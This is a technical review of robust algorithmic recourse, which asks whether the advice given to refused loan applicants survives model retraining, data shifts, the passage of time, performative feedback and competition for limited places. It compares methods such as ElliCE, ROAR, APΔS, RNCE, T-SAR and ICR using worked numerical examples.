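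In an invented example, a bank's model gives income and credit history a weight of 1 each and approves anyone who scores at least 2. Both features have an average of zero, and the applicant is average on both. The data determine the weight of income well, with a curvature of 4, and that of credit history poorly, with a curvature of 0.25. For ε = 0.02, the formula allows weights from 0.9 to 1.1 for income and from 0.6 to 1.4 for credit history. Under the current model, the applicant needs to gain two points in either feature. To satisfy every model in the set, she needs 2.22 points of income or 3.33 points of credit history. ElliCE would therefore recommend raising income, the feature whose weight the data determine more precisely, whereas ROAR's box lets both weights vary by the same amount.

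Turbal and colleagues tested ElliCE on models retrained with new seeds, models with random noise added to their weights, and models with deliberately perturbed weights. They counted a recommendation as robust only if every test model accepted it. For neural networks on the HELOC home equity data, all of ElliCE's recommendations passed all three tests. An interval method did almost as well, with slightly larger changes, but took 242 seconds compared with ElliCE's 1.8. On a diabetes dataset, at least 98% of ElliCE's recommendations passed each test, compared with 86%, 40% and 31% of ROAR's, though ROAR's recommendations required smaller changes.

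The guarantee has two gaps. First, for neural networks, ElliCE treats everything except the last layer as fixed, but retraining changes the other layers too. Second, and more fundamentally, the Rashomon set contains models that fit the old data well, but after a real shift the bank will choose a model that fits the new data and may fit the old data badly. If interest rates rise and income stops predicting repayment, the best available model may give income a weight of 0.3, but no model in the example's ellipsoid goes below 0.9. ElliCE therefore protects people well when the bank chooses arbitrarily among models that fit the old data well, but less reliably when the data shifts.

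### What caution costs

Advice could demand a lot of effort because no easier advice is safe, or because the program failed to find it. We can't tell which from ROAR's result, because its objective can have several local minima even for a linear model, and following the gradient may end in the wrong one. In *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024) give an algorithm that they prove finds the best possible answer for logistic regression and similar models when each parameter can move by up to α. It changes one feature at a time, always the one that helps most against the current worst model. It pauses whenever a feature reaches zero, because the worst model changes there, and continues until the added effort would outweigh the improvement. In their experiments, it ran 10 to 100 times faster than ROAR.

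Assuming that all parameters move against the applicant at once is harsh, and it gets harsher as features are added. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) limits the combined change instead. Its experiments use an L¹ limit, which means the absolute changes in all the parameters add up to at most α. In the one-feature example with α = 0.1, the worst case is now that the whole change falls on the slope. The applicant then needs 0.9x − 2 ≥ 0, or a rating of at least 2.22, and her cost rises by 22% instead of 33%.

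Under this limit, the worst model always differs from the original in a single parameter, the one attached to the largest feature value. With d features there are only 2d candidates for the worst model, since each parameter can go up or down. The algorithm finds the best recommendation for each candidate and keeps the one that takes the least effort. Kyaw and colleagues state their theorem for every L^p limit with finite p, but the single-parameter result holds only for p = 1. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change (p = 2), spreading the change across several parameters can lower the score more. For feature values of 3 and 4 and a limit of 0.1, changing one parameter lowers the score by at most 0.4, while changing both in proportion to their feature values lowers it by 0.5. The experiments all use p = 1, so the mistake does not affect them.

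Kyaw and colleagues compare methods by "price", the loss under the worst allowed model plus λ times the cost of the recommended change. For logistic regression, letting every parameter move by α raised the price by 14% to 210% compared with the L¹ limit. Under the L¹ limit, ROAR's prices were 21% to 100% higher than the optimal algorithm's on German Credit and 63% to 2,500% higher on the business loans. A good part of ROAR's price therefore came from failing to find the best recommendation rather than from protecting against model changes.

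Comparing the two limits needs more care, because each price is measured at that limit's own worst case. With 28 features, the harsher limit allows up to 28 times as much total change, so the L¹ limit gives a lower price mainly because it protects against less change. For neural networks on the business loans, with λ = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the price was 0.66 under the L¹ limit and 95 under the harsher one. Cost gets so little weight here that a price of 95 must be almost entirely loss, so the program had probably found no advice that the worst model would accept.

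For a logistic regression trained on the later business loans, the L¹ method gave the best balance when applicants needed a high chance of approval, but ROAR with the harsher limit did better when a lower chance was enough. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that the model changed much more than the α they had allowed for. The L¹ algorithm takes about three minutes per person on German Credit and eleven on the business loans, while the algorithm for the harsher limit takes a fraction of a millisecond.

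None of these algorithms restricts its recommendations to possible changes, so a program has to adjust them afterwards, for example by choosing exactly one marital status or limiting a rise in age to two years. On German Credit with logistic regression, the safest recommendations were no longer reachable after this adjustment.

### Using a forecast of the next model

A bank usually knows something about its next model. It may intend to tighten its lending, or already have a draft of the new model. It therefore has less reason to plan for the worst than a bank that knows nothing. Kayastha and colleagues borrow learning augmentation from algorithm design, an approach in which a program uses a forecast but limits the damage if the forecast is wrong.

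Suppose the bank expects its score to change from x − 2 to x − 2.1. An applicant who trusts the forecast has to gain 1.1 points, for a rating of 2.1, instead of the 1.33 points she would need for approval under the worst model. If the forecast is wrong and the bank adopts the worst model, she scores −0.21 and the bank refuses her. A rating between 2.1 and 2.33 would still work if the forecast is right and would leave her less at risk if it is wrong.

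The general method compares any recommendation x′ with two ideals. One is x_r, the best recommendation for someone who plans for the worst, and the other is x_c, the best for someone who fully trusts the forecast θ̂. Writing J(x′, θ) for the price of x′ under model θ, Kayastha and colleagues define

R(x′) = max over θ of J(x′, θ) − max over θ of J(x_r, θ)

C(x′) = J(x′, θ̂) − J(x_c, θ̂)

R is the amount x′ adds to the worst-case penalty, and C is the amount it adds to the penalty if the forecast is correct. R is called robustness and C consistency, although lower values are better for both. The program minimises βR + (1 − β)C, where β = 1 ignores the forecast and β = 0 relies on it completely. The algorithm is proven to find the best answer only at these two extremes, and only for logistic regression and similar models.

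In their experiments, accepting a slightly worse outcome in the worst case often reduced C a great deal, so a little trust in a forecast brought much of its benefit. A person who had trusted the forecast completely could also gain protection against the worst case, but she had to give up more to get it.

A further experiment tested forecasts with errors of different sizes against a model trained on shifted data. With full trust in the forecast, recommendations got much worse as the error grew. With partial trust, the effect of an error was less regular, and a wrong forecast sometimes led to better recommendations than the correct one.

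The method takes the forecast as given, and Kayastha and colleagues don't settle how a bank should produce it. They suggest that a bank could predict how applicants who follow the advice will change the data, an effect discussed in a later section. For now, the bank's own plans are probably a more reliable source. The bank decides when to retrain and on which records, so it can forecast its next model far better than the applicant or an outside adviser can.

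## Do robust recommendations survive model changes they were not designed for?

Researchers usually test a recourse method on model changes of their own choosing, so scores for the same method vary widely. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) reports that every recommendation the recourse method ROAR made on the HELOC home equity data survived retraining. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) tested ROAR on the same data with new network layouts and new random starts, and only about 59% of its recommendations survived. The two teams also configured ROAR differently, so a bank can't tell from these figures how many of its own applicants' recommendations would survive.

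### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust" refers to different problems in different parts of this literature. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, sorts 35 methods into four groups by the kind of robustness they address.

- Robustness to model changes (18 methods) means that a rating of 6 still brings approval after the bank updates the model's parameters.
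- Robustness to model multiplicity (3 methods) means that it also brings approval under other models that predict about equally well. No shift in the data is needed, and the other models can be of a different type.
- Robustness to noisy execution (9 methods) means that she still gets the loan if she only reaches 5.9.
- Robustness to input changes (5 methods) means that an applicant with an income of 4.9 gets similar advice.

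In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, each case has a different modifier (what changes). The target (what should stay stable) is the recommendation itself for input changes, and the decision on a person who follows it for the other three.

A recommendation that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. If the bank's model ignores how long people have lived at their address, the applicant can miss a target for that feature without harm, but a retrained model might lower her score for missing it. If her credit rating is 0, a change in that feature's weight wouldn't affect her score, but a drop in the rating would.

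The survey also found that most papers compared a new method with at most two other robust ones.

### The same advice, tested on eight kinds of change

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones under model changes, defined broadly to include new architectures. They used four datasets: Breast Cancer (569 records), Diabetes (768), Wine Quality (6,497) and HELOC (8,291). Only HELOC concerns lending. On Breast Cancer, a "recommendation" is a changed set of tumour measurements, which no patient could act on, but finding one is the same mathematical problem.

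For each dataset, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five small neural networks that differed only in their random start. Each method made one recommendation for each of up to 250 test cases that a network had classified unfavourably. They kept these recommendations fixed and tested them on 200 replacements for each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. No method had access to the replacements when it made its recommendations.

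| Kind of change | How the replacement differs | Test predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training records drawn again at random, with repeats | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different number or width of layers | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Different random start | 4.57% |
| Label update | Outcomes flipped for 1%, 5% or 10% of records | 3.69% |
| Training settings | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
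| Data addition | 5% to 20% more records | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% fewer records | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Every parameter moved at random within a small limit | 0.95% |

The last column lets us compare the sizes of changes that have no other common scale. For example, two networks with different architectures have no matching parameters, but we can still count how often their predictions differ.

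Bounded parameter changes alter the fewest predictions, and two of the six robust methods, RNCE and APΔS, offer guarantees for this kind of change. RNCE's certificate covers every combination of parameter changes within a limit. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that checking every combination exactly is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm is likely to exist. The paper therefore introduces APΔS, which tests random combinations. If a recommendation leads to approval under all of 1,378 randomly altered networks, there is 99.9% confidence that it would do so under at least 99.5% of the allowed networks.

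On Breast Cancer, 94% of APΔS's recommendations survived bounded parameter changes, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new random start. That 11% is far below the 50% we might expect for a point right on the boundary. APΔS finds the smallest changes of any method tested, and changes that small may depend on peculiarities of one network. Jiang and colleagues' survey cites a related finding that popular methods can produce counterfactuals indistinguishable from adversarial examples.

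Three methods held up under every kind of model change on every dataset. RobX never fell below 99.4%, RNCE never fell below 95%, and BetaRCE stayed above 91%. BetaRCE had some advantage because it prepared its recommendations using bootstrap models, and bootstrapping altered more predictions than any other kind of change.

Stępka and colleagues had already tested BetaRCE on model changes it was not set up for. They set it to produce recommendations that at least 90% of future models would accept. When it was set up for new random starts but tested on bootstrap models, 80.5% or 86.6% of recommendations survived, depending on the method that supplied the initial recommendation. When it was both set up for and tested on bootstrap models, the figures were 84.7% and 87.7%. Setting it up for the wrong change therefore lowered survival by about one to four percentage points. The matched results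 were also below 90%, perhaps because some candidates passed BetaRCE's check by luck.

RobX's near-perfect score depends on its settings. Kostrzewa and Zięba set its stability threshold separately for each network, at about 0.74 or higher on HELOC. Stępka and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, and with one choice of noise only 81% of RobX's recommendations on HELOC survived bootstrap retraining.

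### How one score can mislead

A method can look robust because its score leaves out the people it failed. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report four figures.

- Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns a recommendation at all.
- Base validity is the share of those recommendations that the current model accepts.
- Empirical robustness is the average share of replacement models that accept a recommendation, counting only recommendations that the current model accepts.
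- End-to-end robustness is the product of the other three.

On Wine Quality, ROAR with LIME has an empirical robustness of 93.1%, not far below RNCE's 98.9%. But the original network accepts only 72.8% of its recommendations. Its end-to-end robustness, the average share of requests that produce advice that works both before and after a model change, is therefore 67.8%. That is lower than the 82.0% of an ordinary method that recommends copying the nearest favourable training record. LIME is the likely cause, as it was on German Credit.

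On the Breast Cancer dataset, APΔS returned no recommendation for 9.6% of requests because its search reached the 30-second time limit.

The table gives end-to-end robustness averaged over all eight kinds of change, and the average size of the recommended change on HELOC.

| Method | Breast Cancer | Wine Quality | HELOC | Distance on HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 0.435 |
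| Nearest record | 94.8% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 53.1% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 0.363 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 0.487 |
| ROAR with LIME | 94.6% | 67.8% | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 |

These averages give every kind of model change equal weight, which a bank would not do. On Breast Cancer, Wachter's method scored 96% under bounded parameter changes and 50% under a new random start. A bank that always retrains from a new random start should expect a score close to 50%, not the average of 67.8%.

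### What a certificate covers

APΔS's 11% is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only networks whose parameters stay within a set distance of the old ones, about 0.0075 on Breast Cancer. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured distances of 0.62 to 0.71 for bootstrap networks trained from new random starts, far outside that limit.

Widening the domain to include the plausible new networks didn't help. With the larger distance, APΔS found no recommendation for any of the cases Kostrzewa and Zięba tried on Breast Cancer or Diabetes. The wider domain also contains a vast number of networks that no training run would produce, and no candidate it tried was valid for enough of the networks in the domain.

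The choice of distance probably explains much of APΔS's uneven record. Kostrzewa and Zięba set it by briefly training each network on reserved data and recording the largest parameter change. On Breast Cancer, the reserved data contain 57 records, enough for only eight training steps of roughly 0.001 each. On HELOC, they contain 829 records, and the distance was nearly 0.05. APΔS therefore guarded against much smaller changes on Breast Cancer, where it did worst. Marzari and colleagues had used a distance of 0.11 on Diabetes, over ten times Kostrzewa and Zięba's, and all 50 of their recommendations survived retraining on twice as much data. But they tested only one retrained network per dataset.

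RNCE's certificate covered parameter changes of only 0.005, yet on average between 97.9% and 99.2% of its recommendations survived retraining, depending on the dataset. The certificate can't explain this, because most of the retrained networks were outside the range it covered. A different way of retraining could invalidate many of the same recommendations without contradicting the certificate.

The wide margin that the test requires probably helps. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 parameters, and each may move by up to 0.005. If they all move by the full amount in the direction that lowers an applicant's score, it falls by 5. If they move at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.09. RNCE has to allow for the drop of 5, while the random samples in APΔS almost never produce a change near that size. A recommendation that passes RNCE's test therefore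 tends to lie far enough inside the approved region that modest changes to the boundary don't reach it.

RNCE recommends only the features of real training records, which may also help. On HELOC, copying the nearest favourable record gives 83.1%, and RNCE's stricter choice of record raises this to 99.2% while requiring about 10% more change. So the test selects more durable advice but doesn't guarantee that it will last.

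Other recent guarantees have similar limits. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) prove that the probability of the desired outcome can fall by at most 2√(K/2), where K measures how far an update moves the model's probability distribution over its parameters. In their example, each update adds 1% of the data and K stays below 0.0005, so the probability can fall by at most about three percentage points. If K reached 0.5, the bound would be 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

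### The price in distance

For each feature, Kostrzewa and Zięba divide the recommended change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a record's value and the median. The distances in the table are averages of these ratios over all of a dataset's features. If the typical gap for savings were €2,000 and every feature changed by the same multiple of its own typical gap, a distance of 0.959 would mean a change of €1,918 in savings, and a distance of 1.367 would mean a change of €2,734.

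Those two distances belong to the two settings of RobX on HELOC. The strict setting requires a 43% greater distance, but both settings score 100%, so the test showed no benefit from the extra distance. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they used RNCE's certificate to protect HELOC recommendations against larger parameter changes. The average distance, on their own scale, rose from 0.083 to 0.150, although every recommendation had already survived retraining at the lower distance.

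Even when larger changes make recommendations more robust, the last few percentage points can require much larger ones. On HELOC, APΔS reaches 93.8% robustness with a distance of 0.363, and RobX needs 2.6 times that distance to reach 100%. With APΔS, about 6 people in 100 would get no advice or advice that fails, while with RobX everyone would have to do far more. Applicants may not prefer RobX. Someone who could have made the smaller change but gives up on the larger one doesn't get the loan, yet the benchmark counts her recommendation as a success.

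Greater distance alone doesn't make a recommendation robust, either. Wachter's recommendations on HELOC cover a greater distance than APΔS's but survive only about half the time. These figures also don't measure effort, because the benchmark lets every method change any feature, including those a person can't alter. None of the studies in Jiang and colleagues' survey asked people how they react when advice fails after retraining.

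### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark covers only numerical features, yes-or-no decisions and small neural networks. It omits some recent methods, such as ElliCE (Turbal and colleagues). Its bounded parameter changes are random, so they don't test the worst cases that RNCE's certificate covers.

For a bank, the biggest limitation is that none of the eight changes is a shift that actually happened. Kostrzewa and Zięba resampled records, deleted some, added others from the same population and flipped outcomes at random. Such changes move the decision boundary a little in various directions. A recession could move it against the same kinds of borrower everywhere, because their outcomes would worsen together. In Rawal and colleagues' bail data, almost all of the recommendations from one logistic regression failed under a new one after a gap of two years. A margin that withstands every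 resampled model in the benchmark could still be too small for a change like that.

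## What happens when time passes or many people follow the advice?

Like a recession, the passage of time can work steadily against applicants, as when prices rise faster than wages. The advice itself can do the same if many people follow it and the bank then retrains its model on their records.

### Advice for a later date

In the earlier one-feature example, an applicant with an income rating of 1 needed a 2 for approval. Suppose the rating compares her salary with current prices, and she earns the missing point through a promotion that takes a year to get. Meanwhile, inflation lowers her rating by 0.05 a month. She ends the year at 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4, and the bank refuses her even though its model hasn't changed. To reach 2, she needed to gain 1.6 points instead of 1.

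*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature from its causes and a random noise term. The causes include the values of features at earlier times, and a trend can push a feature up or down. If the bank gives its advice at time t and the applicant needs a period τ to carry it out, her action adds an amount θ to some of her features at time t + τ. The task is to find the θ that takes the least effort and makes the expected output of the bank's model at least ½ at that later time. The features change over time, but the bank's model and the relation between features and outcomes stay fixed.

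A proof shows that if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and variability don't change over time, the best advice for today is also the best for any later date. This covers the situation that Karimi and colleagues assumed in their footnote. If there is a trend, the best advice depends on when the person will act. Asking for new advice later doesn't solve the problem, because that advice will also take time to carry out.

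Chance can also make advice fail. To give the most personal kind of causal advice, a program infers the applicant's noise terms from her current features (perhaps she earns more than is typical for her education) and holds them fixed. But next year's noise is still unknown, and De Toni and colleagues prove that no method can recover her exact future unless the noise has zero variance. In their simulations, personal advice failed more often as the noise grew, even when there was no trend and the program used the true causal model.

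They also prove that for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay will make it too small. In the inflation example, the cautious advice to gain 1.33 points, which ROAR's worst case gave for the same model, would work for six months and fail in the seventh. The theorem still leaves some room for fixed margins, because the trend is chosen after the margin is set. A bank that knows inflation will be mild can set a margin that lasts until a given deadline, but it would need a forecast, which their own algorithm, T-SAR, also starts from.

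T-SAR uses an estimate of the process to draw many possible versions of the applicant's features at time t + τ. It finds the version for which the current advice works worst, adjusts θ to improve the model's output in that case, and repeats. It stops when the advice works for every version drawn or when adjusting θ no longer helps. A penalty keeps θ small and weakens as the search goes on.

The researchers added artificial trends to three datasets covering loans, income and reoffending, and estimated the causal equations from the first 50 time steps. They compared T-SAR with three older methods, each with a small and a large margin. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of T-SAR's advice that worked, and the second is the best result among the six alternatives.

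| Time step | Loan | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82%, 92% | 98%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| 60 | 89%, 65% | 95%, 97% | 100%, 94% |
| 70 | 84%, 66% | 95%, 97% | 99%, 96% |
| 100 | 72%, 39% | 96%, 97% | 78%, 87% |

The table shows a clear advantage for T-SAR only on Loan, although comparing it with the best of six picked in hindsight puts T-SAR at a disadvantage. On Loan, the trend affected income, and T-SAR told people to act on income while the older methods did not. The 72% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the advice probably worked for nearly everyone in most runs and for almost nobody in the others.

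On COMPAS, the estimate understated the trend, and T-SAR fell behind by step 100. With the true process instead of an estimate, it beat all the alternatives. A bank would have to forecast its applicants' circumstances about as accurately as it makes its best forecasts. Nobody has tested the method on people who actually reapplied, because lenders keep those records private.

De Toni and colleagues also consider a bank that retrains its model over time. For a linear model with d features, where no weight or feature exceeds k in size, the expected change in an applicant's score is at most k√d times the sum of the distance the weights move and the distance her features move. (The theorem as printed leaves this factor off the second distance, but its corollary includes it.) Advice can therefore fail because the weights change or because her features change, and a method that guards only against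 new weights does not address the second cause.

### Predictions that change their own data

A lender's forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and the higher payments cause some defaults, so that the actual default rate is 5% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank first predicts 5%, it sees 7.5%. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, then sees 8.75%. With further retraining, the rate approaches 10%, where the prediction matches the actual rate and retraining no longer changes it.

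*Performative Prediction* provides the general theory. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, so that retraining gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that *that* model would produce:

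stable: θ_S minimises, over θ, the loss of θ on D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises, over θ, the loss of θ on D(θ)

In the small example, the stable prediction of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09. If the bank predicted 0% and charged accordingly, 5% of borrowers would default and the error would be 0.05. The forecast would be too low, but the error would be smaller because fewer people would default and rare events are easier to predict.

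Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. Here each extra point of predicted risk causes half a point of defaults, so the gap halves with each retraining. If it caused a point and a half, each retraining would take the bank further from the stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any algorithm that updates continually and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable model can be the one with the highest loss of all, when each model is measured on the data that result from its use.

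Stability is attractive to a person who has been given a recommendation. If the bank's model is already the best one for a population in which people follow its advice, the bank has no reason to change the model just because they do.

### When advice defeats itself

Most banks aren't in that position. Suppose a bank finds that 900 of 1,000 borrowers with a high account balance on the day they applied repaid their loans, compared with 600 of 1,000 with a low balance. This balance is the only feature in its model, and the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. It therefore tells refused applicants to come back with a higher balance.

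Six hundred of them borrow the money from a relative for a day. The bank lends to them, and 360 repay, the same 60% as before, because holding the money for a day doesn't change their ability to repay. When the bank retrains its model, 1,260 of its 1,600 high-balance borrowers have repaid, or 79%. The bank then uses the new model to refuse all high-balance applicants, so following the advice no longer helps, and the careful savers who never needed it are refused too.

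Now suppose the feature is having an expensive debt. Suppose also that 90% of people without one repay the bank's loan, 60% of people with one do, and the debt's monthly payments cause the whole difference. If 600 people pay off their debts, 540 of them repay the bank's loan. The repayment rate among borrowers without such a debt stays at 90%, and the advice keeps working however many people follow it.

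König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, turn this contrast into a theory. They assume that the bank retrains on a mixture of its original data and data from refused people who acted on their advice, and keeps the same cut-off. A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if

L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x) for every x in the group and every mixture

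Here L̂(x) is 1 if the original model accepts an applicant with features x and 0 if it doesn't, and L̂ᵐ is the best possible model for the mixture. So retraining must never turn an acceptance into a rejection, whether one applicant in a hundred follows the advice or nearly all do.

König and colleagues prove that the model's estimates for accepted profiles stay the same if and only if knowing who acted on advice wouldn't help predict the outcome, given everyone's current features. Knowing this would help a lot in the balance example, where a high balance goes with a 60% chance of repaying for one group and 90% for the other. It wouldn't help at all in the debt example.

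If no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, the condition can fail only because of effects, meaning features that creditworthiness influences, such as the high balance. The obvious danger is advice to change an effect. A subtler danger remains even when the advice concerns only causes of creditworthiness, because a model that uses effects to decide whom to refuse may be selecting people by a hidden quality that they still have when they reapply.

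In the paper's hiring example, applicants without a degree are qualified only if their autonomy, which nobody observes, is above 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a degree, 0.45 is enough. Among people without a degree, only the qualified are active on the code-sharing site GitHub, while all graduates are active there. The company therefore refuses people with neither a degree nor any activity, all of whom have autonomy below 0.55. If they then earn degrees, 18% of them become qualified, so the degree helps them, but less than the 55% rate among earlier graduates suggested. Once they make up a fifth of all graduates, the qualified share falls to about 48%, and a model with a 50% cut-off rejects everyone with a degree.

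König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice about causes is safe from this problem. The first is that the hidden influences take new random values before the person reapplies, as with a psychiatric patient's mood on a given day. This seems doubtful for borrowers, since careful people tend to stay careful. The second is that a person's old and new features reveal the hidden influences equally well, which is true of linear models with additive noise. A bank would find this hard to verify because the influences are hidden.

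The researchers compared ordinary counterfactual explanations, causal recourse (which accounts for side effects between features) and advice restricted to causes of the outcome. They used simulations with five kinds of equations and a causal model fitted to college admissions data. In the admissions model, the share of people accepted after following counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% once the model was refitted. With advice restricted to causes, acceptance rates didn't fall in any setting. However, the researchers made effects easier to change than causes, and every setting had just one of each, so the first two methods were bound to choose the effect. The results therefore show how far acceptance rates can fall, but they don't measure how often ordinary advice would cause such a drop.

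### Advice that changes the outcome

The method of recommending changes only to causes was published before the theory that explains its advantage. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome that the model is meant to predict changes. Their method searches for the least demanding action that would give the person at least a chosen probability p of the good outcome itself, which for a lender is repayment. The search doesn't use the current model's prediction.

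She still needs the bank to accept her, and a short argument shows when it will. Suppose the bank's scores are accurate on average for people who took the action, so that their average score is p. Let t be the cut-off and η the share accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so p can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (p − t)/(1 − t)

With p = 95% and a cut-off of 50%, at least 90% are accepted. A stricter lender with a cut-off of 80% can guarantee only 75%. To guarantee 90%, it would have to recommend actions that make repayment even more likely.

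The table shows results for a simulated employer who predicts programming skill from experience, education and GitHub statistics. For the causal methods, the target was 95% confidence in acceptance (causal recourse) or improvement (ICR).

| Advice | People who became skilled | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
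| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

Causal recourse recommended polishing GitHub profiles, while ICR recommended studying or gaining experience, which took about a hundred times the effort. The researchers chose these effort values, but the order is realistic because gaming a model is usually less work than becoming qualified. In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model. Causal recourse improved the outcome for 49% of people with an effort of 2.44, and ICR improved it for 95% with an effort of 4.08.

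The refitted models in these tests were trained on data that included nobody who had followed advice. This explains why, on a simulated Covid screening dataset, refitted models accepted nearly all the people whom the first two methods had told to suppress their symptoms, although almost none of them had become less likely to be infected. Advice can pass an ordinary retraining test and still fail once the training data includes people who followed it.

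König and colleagues also argue that a lender that guarantees advice which doesn't improve anyone's ability to repay has committed itself to misjudging people. Honouring old recommendations, as proposed earlier, costs banks much less if the people who follow them really are better borrowers. The researchers don't want ICR to replace other explanations, though. A person refused because of her country of origin needs to know that to contest the decision, even if improvement-focused advice would never mention it.

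The method requires causal knowledge. Tailoring advice to one individual takes the full set of causal equations. A weaker version requires only the causal graph, which shows what influences what, and the assumption that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. This version predicts the effect of an action from people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. Lenders rarely have either the equations or the graph, and they can't tell from their records alone whether, say, closing a credit card makes someone more likely to repay or is just something that reliable people do. A lender that gets the graph wrong may recommend changing something that is only correlated with repayment, mistaking it for a cause.

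### Costs that fall on other people

The careful savers in the balance example lost their loans because of advice given to somebody else. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, use the economists' term "external cost" for such effects and measure them by simulation. The simulation ran for 50 rounds, and nobody new entered the population. In each round, 5% of the people labelled in the data as belonging to the unfavourable class followed a counterfactual explanation, and the model then continued training on the changed data.

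Every explanation method tested shifted both the data and the model. On artificial data with overlapping classes, the final model classified up to nearly 25% of people differently from the original. On credit card default data, the F-score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by more than ten percentage points on average for the worst-affected method. Models that were weak to begin with tended to be affected most.

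The boundary moved in the opposite direction from König and colleagues' theory, because the simulation counts everyone who followed the advice as a good borrower from then on. The model learns that people just past the old boundary are safe, so its approval standard drops and the next group needs to change even less. A bank in this position would lend to more and more people who can't repay. A real bank would eventually see the defaults and tighten its standards or stop giving advice, which would hurt later applicants who could have used the advice. Both simulations are extreme cases, and which one a lender resembles depends on how soon repayment records arrive.

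To limit the damage, Altmeyer and colleagues tried asking people to go further past the boundary, penalising recommendations that the current model would fit badly, and pulling recommendations towards the average member of the favourable class. These changes reduced the shifts on artificial data but worked less well on real data. All of them require more of the person who receives the advice to protect everyone else, and the researchers leave open how to divide that burden.

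### Competing for limited places

If a public agency can fund only a fixed number of grants, advice can fail even when it makes people better qualified and the scoring model never changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which four people apply for two places and the cut-off turns out to be 0.51. The two who miss out raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply alongside two newcomers. One newcomer scores higher, so only one of the two reapplicants gets in.

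They simulate this process over many rounds and measure reliability and feasibility. Reliability is the acceptance rate among people who carried out their advice and reapplied. Feasibility is the share of recently refused people who carry out their advice and reapply. Some people give up, and harder changes fail more often. When the advice was just to reach the most recent cut-off, reliability was only about 40%.

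Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in the simulation. One part learns what score refused applicants should aim for, given who is likely to reapply in the next T rounds. The other learns which changes reach that score with the least difficulty. Together they gave a better balance of reliability and feasibility than any alternative tested, including a fixed safety margin on top of the old cut-off. But advice that had to last for five rounds instead of one required higher scores, and fewer people managed to follow it. The researchers describe validity over the T rounds as guaranteed, but the program only learns to make reliability high on average, and they acknowledge having no proof that the training converges to a good solution.

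However targets are chosen, the number of places limits how many people can succeed. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that if 40 of every 100 applicants are accepted, at most 40 of the 60 who were refused can succeed next time, and that would mean displacing everyone who was accepted before. In his experiments, directing people to the old cut-off made them put in effort but mostly moved the cut-off, and barely raised the share of refused applicants who got in.

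He compares giving everyone the same higher target with giving each person a different one and advising some people not to try. Personal targets achieved the highest success rates, but often at unnecessary cost. On census data where the model predicts high income, allowing people to make larger changes raised the success rate under personal targets from 9.6% to 51.4%, at an average cost of 1.11. A common target achieved about the same rate at an average cost of 0.61.

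Deciding who should try also raises a question of fairness that doesn't arise when each person is advised separately. On another income dataset, the program gave recommendations to 84% of the refused men who could have reached the old cut-off and 67% of the women in the same position. Men's chance of acceptance rose by 23 percentage points and women's by 11. Jabbari had set the program only to balance total effort against total success, so it filled the fixed number of places without regard to who got them.

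## Is robustness distinct from generalisation, and how much of it is possible?

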